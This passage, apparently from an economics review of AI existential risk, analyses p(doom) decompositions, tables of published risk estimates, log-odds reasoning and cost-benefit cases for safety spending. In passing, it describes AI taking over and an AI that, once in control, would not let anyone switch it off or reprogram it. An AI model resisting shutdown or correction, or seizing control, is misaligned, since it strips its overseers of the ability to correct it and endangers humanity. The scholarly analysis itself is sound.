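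AI may also be just the next in a long series of dangerous technologies, as Thorstad's argument about future inventions and Rendall's suspicion that existential risks are multiplying both suggest. If so, surviving AI would give humanity only a short period of lower risk.

A single figure for the risk can hide these differences. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which takes its title from the informal name for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, breaks that probability into four parts. They are the chance p₁ that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives, the chance p₂ that it then takes over, the chance p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and the chance p₄ that its goals start out right but nobody can correct them later. Together they give

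p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four chances are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%, and two-thirds of that comes at the moment of takeover. If AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30% and p₄ is 50%, p(doom) is about 20%, but more than half of it comes later. Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers only as illustrations. In most of their examples, the later disaster comes 50 years after the takeover, which would still count as this century's risk if the takeover happened soon. A delay of 300 years would make it part of the later risk, which changes the value of surviving this century.

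### Current estimates and the periods they cover

Many published estimates of the risk from AI don't state the period they cover. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite two that do. Ord's estimate was 10% over a century, the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10% by 2070. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose answers varied with the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner cite a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus and a list of well-known people's estimates from the campaign group PauseAI.

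| Whose estimate | Risk from AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Next 100 years |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | More than 10% | To 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median 5% or 10%, mean above 10% | Varies with the question |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% | To 2100 |
| A group of "superforecasters" | 0.38% | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | About 50% | Not stated |
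| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | More than 95% | Not stated |

The Metaculus figure is for extinction or near-extinction, while most of the other figures also include permanent disempowerment. It may be too low, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't lose any points if everyone dies.

Carlsmith's 10% covers about half a century. If the danger continued at the same rate, the risk would compound to about 19% over a full century. If people face the danger only once, the risk stays at 10%. So even comparing two of these estimates requires an assumption about later risk, and the table doesn't include any estimates of it.

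### Comparing a 5% risk with a 50% risk

Suppose that AI makes up practically all of this century's risk, and that an optimist puts it at 5% and a pessimist at 50%. Each can cut it by a tenth for this century only. The formula f·v·r₁/r₂, which divides this century's risk by the later risk, then gives these values:

| What follows this century | Optimist (5%) | Pessimist (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The danger returns at the same level every century | 0.1v | 0.1v |
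| Later risk is 1% for both | 0.5v | 5v |
| Later risk is 0.5% for the optimist and 5% for the pessimist | 1v | 1v |
| Later risk is 1% for the optimist and 20% for the pessimist | 0.5v | 0.25v |

The pessimist should value the cut less than the optimist only in the last case. In general, this happens only if the pessimist's estimate of later risk exceeds the optimist's by a larger factor than their estimates for this century differ by, which is ten here. If the optimist expects a later risk of 1% per century, the pessimist has to expect more than 10% in every later century. If the optimist expects 10%, no pessimist can meet the condition, because a risk cannot exceed 100%.

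The paradox is a bigger problem for people who fear AI because they distrust institutions than for people who think the engineering is hard. Growiec and Prettner give several reasons why it is hard to build an AI with the right goals. One is that people may get only a single attempt, because an AI that has taken control will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. That is a reason to expect one very dangerous event, but it has little bearing on the risk in later centuries. Another is that companies and countries are racing each other and leave too little time for safety. The same rivalry would probably shape the next dangerous technology too, so someone who fears AI mainly for this reason should raise their estimates of both the risk from AI and the risk in later centuries.

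Someone unsure which view is right can average the values, weighted by how likely each view seems. If the optimist and the pessimist both think there is a 20% chance that later risk is 1% and an 80% chance that the danger returns at the same level, the cut is worth about 0.2v to the optimist and 1.1v to the pessimist.

The three views also differ on what a delay is worth. A pessimist might think that AI will bring a single 50% risk of extinction whenever people build it, and that all other dangers come to 1% per century. The future is then worth 50v if people build AI this century. If they wait until the next century and face the same risk then, it is worth 0.99 × (v + 50v), or about 50.5v, so the delay gains only half a century's value. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, without any delay would gain 5v. If people used the century of delay to make that same cut, the total gain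 would be about 5.4v. For someone who cares mainly about the long future, almost all the value of a pause therefore comes from the safety work people do during it.

### How far the same effort moves the risk

So far the optimist and the pessimist could both cut the risk by a tenth, but the same effort may achieve less when the situation is nearly hopeless. Ord's log-odds scale allows for this. If p is the chance of survival and an effort adds a small fixed amount, d, to its log odds, then p rises by about

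p(1 − p)d

An effort that raises the odds of survival by 10% increases the probability of survival most when that probability is about 50%. The increase is close to zero when either survival or disaster is nearly certain, as the table shows.

| Risk from AI this century | Rise in the chance of survival, in percentage points | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if the danger returns every century |
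|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.09v | 0.09v |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.43v | 0.087v |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5v | 0.074v |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4v | 0.048v |
| 95% | 0.47 | 0.47v | 0.005v |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.10v | 0.001v |

If AI is a one-off danger, a given piece of safety work is about five and a half times as valuable at a 50% risk as at a 5% risk, instead of ten times as with a fixed relative cut. At 95%, almost all of that gain is gone. So in one sense, a person as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should value the work less than a person who puts the risk at 20%, because it is less likely to make the difference, however long the future is. If the danger also returns every century, the short future lowers the value much further, and the work is worth about a fifteenth as much at 95% as at 20%.

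Some AI safety researchers who expect a catastrophe like the log-odds scale because it lets them agree with more hopeful colleagues about how good a breakthrough is, even if they disagree about whether it will be enough. A breakthrough might lower one person's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and another's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten times as large in percentage points, but both roughly double the odds of survival. There is also a simple model behind the scale, in which humanity survives if the quality of its safety research passes some unknown threshold. If uncertainty about the threshold follows the S-shaped logistic curve, each equal improvement in quality adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, wherever the threshold is likely to be.

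Other people in the same discussions dispute the use of log odds, at least as a goal. A gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival is better than a plan that gives it a 0.5% chance, because the gamble's overall chance is 0.55%. But the gamble's average log odds are worse, equivalent to a chance of only 0.32%, so somebody trying to maximise log odds would wrongly choose the plan. Log odds can help people estimate what an effort achieves, but they should then convert the answer back into a probability.

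The reasons behind a very high estimate also matter. A person might put the risk at 95% because they think there is a 90% chance that disaster is certain and a 10% chance that the risk is 50%. The effort in the table then adds only 0.24 percentage points, half as much as the table gives for 95%, and the whole gain comes from the case where the risk is 50%. That person should judge work only by how much it would help in that case.

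Nobody has data on how effort changes the risk from AI, so a person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous should not assume the most favourable relationship between the two.

### The value to people alive today

Saving people alive today is enough to justify a good deal of work on AI safety, without any of these arguments about later centuries. About 8.2 billion people are alive now, so a one-percentage-point cut in the chance that AI soon kills everyone saves 82 million lives in expectation, even if humanity dies out from some other cause a century later. Measured this way, a larger danger deserves more effort. A 10% relative cut saves 41 million expected lives if the risk is 5% and 410 million if it is 50%, and a higher risk in later centuries hardly changes these figures.

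These benefits are large enough to be comparable to those of the best ordinary charity. If people have about 40 years left on average, 82 million lives are about 3.3 billion years of life. At the $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses for the best global health programmes, the one-percentage-point reduction would be worth paying about $330 billion for.

Thorstad's arguments do little to weaken this kind of case, and *High risk, low reward* expresses some sympathy for Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk. But a benefit to 8.2 billion people, however large, is not astronomical in Thorstad's sense.

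Shulman and Thornley base their case for reducing catastrophic risk on benefits to people alive today, in terms governments already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, this is about 1.85% per decade. They conclude that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

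Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounted at 7% a year, the package is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive now. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

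The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim is plausible, but this thought experiment is not evidence for it, and on their most cautious figures the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. Most of the package addresses disease, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by one part in 65,000.

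Here pessimism strengthens the case for reducing the risk. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the risk Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. If the risk were ten times lower and the package still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, far below the cost. Spreading the risk evenly over a century may also understate the benefit if AI is a one-off danger that arrives soon. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous time for AI might be more than a decade away, but by April 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for AI that can do all economically valuable work was 2032. If all of Ord's 10% risk fell within a single decade, an American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during that decade would be more than 5%.

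### How much spending the danger justifies

Jones asks the same question for AI alone, and also begins with the case of people who care only about themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average US income of about $85,000 per person.

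What people would pay to remove the risk entirely is not the same as what they should spend, because the money may achieve little. In Jones's model, spending x reduces the risk from δ₀ to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove and α measures how well it works. His baseline assumes that half of the risk is removable and that an entire year's national income, spent on the problem, would remove half of that half. People should go on spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If they face the danger once, in ten years' time, this gives:

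| Risk without any spending | Best spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of national income | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

A higher risk justifies more spending, but spending should rise proportionally less than the risk, because each additional dollar removes less risk and leaves people with less to live on. Even modest concern for future generations, counting them as one more population the size of today's, raises optimal spending on a 1% risk to 29.5% of income.

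These figures depend heavily on how well the spending works. Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of income but was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in his baseline, people facing a 1% risk should spend nothing. At the baseline effectiveness, they should also spend nothing if the risk were only 0.1%, so in this model people who think the risk is low have the strongest reason not to spend on reducing it.

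Other dangers enter Jones's model as a slightly higher discount rate. He expects the effect to be small, and *The Economics of p(doom)* allows a rough check. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to remove a 10% risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over. If the economy then grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts welfare by 3% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever. Adding a background extinction risk of 2% a year, or 86% per century, has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 5%, and the planner would still give up 81%.

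That planner also pays more when the danger from AI is greater. The planner would give up 25% of consumption to remove a 1% risk at the takeover and another 1% risk 50 years later, and 94% if each risk were 10%. This is consistent with Growiec and Prettner's other argument, that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. Here they hold the planner's impatience fixed while the danger from AI rises, and most of the danger comes immediately, so impatience does little to reduce the value of avoiding it. The percentages are not budgets for safety research, because the planner pays them out of the enormous wealth that AI has created and gets complete safety in return, which no research programme can promise.

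Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk the planner would accept in order to have AI at all. The answer depends almost entirely on θ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of:

- 45% if θ is 1
- 0.28% if θ is 1.5
- about 0.001% if θ is 2

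(One passage misprints the second figure as 0.0028%.) If θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good wealth can do, so no growth rate can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything.

The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how far today's consumption is above the minimum that people need to survive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of that minimum, and their results fit a calculation in which today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. People that far above it have almost nothing left to gain from growth. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. That is still below many estimates of the risk from AI, but no longer below nearly all of them.

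Earlier work by Jones, summarised in slides from a November talk (Jones 2025), shows how far the interests of people alive today can instead favour accepting risk from AI. If AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone, people with θ equal to 1 should accept a risk of up to 33%, and people with θ of 2 or 3 should accept 2% at most. But if AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, even people with θ of 3 should accept about 25%. It makes no difference to a selfish person whether cancer or AI kills her, so a large cut in one risk can offset a large rise in the other. Such a person has good reason to spend heavily on making AI safe, but also not to wait very long for AI. Someone who counts later generations has much less reason to hurry, because those generations can have the cures too if humanity survives.
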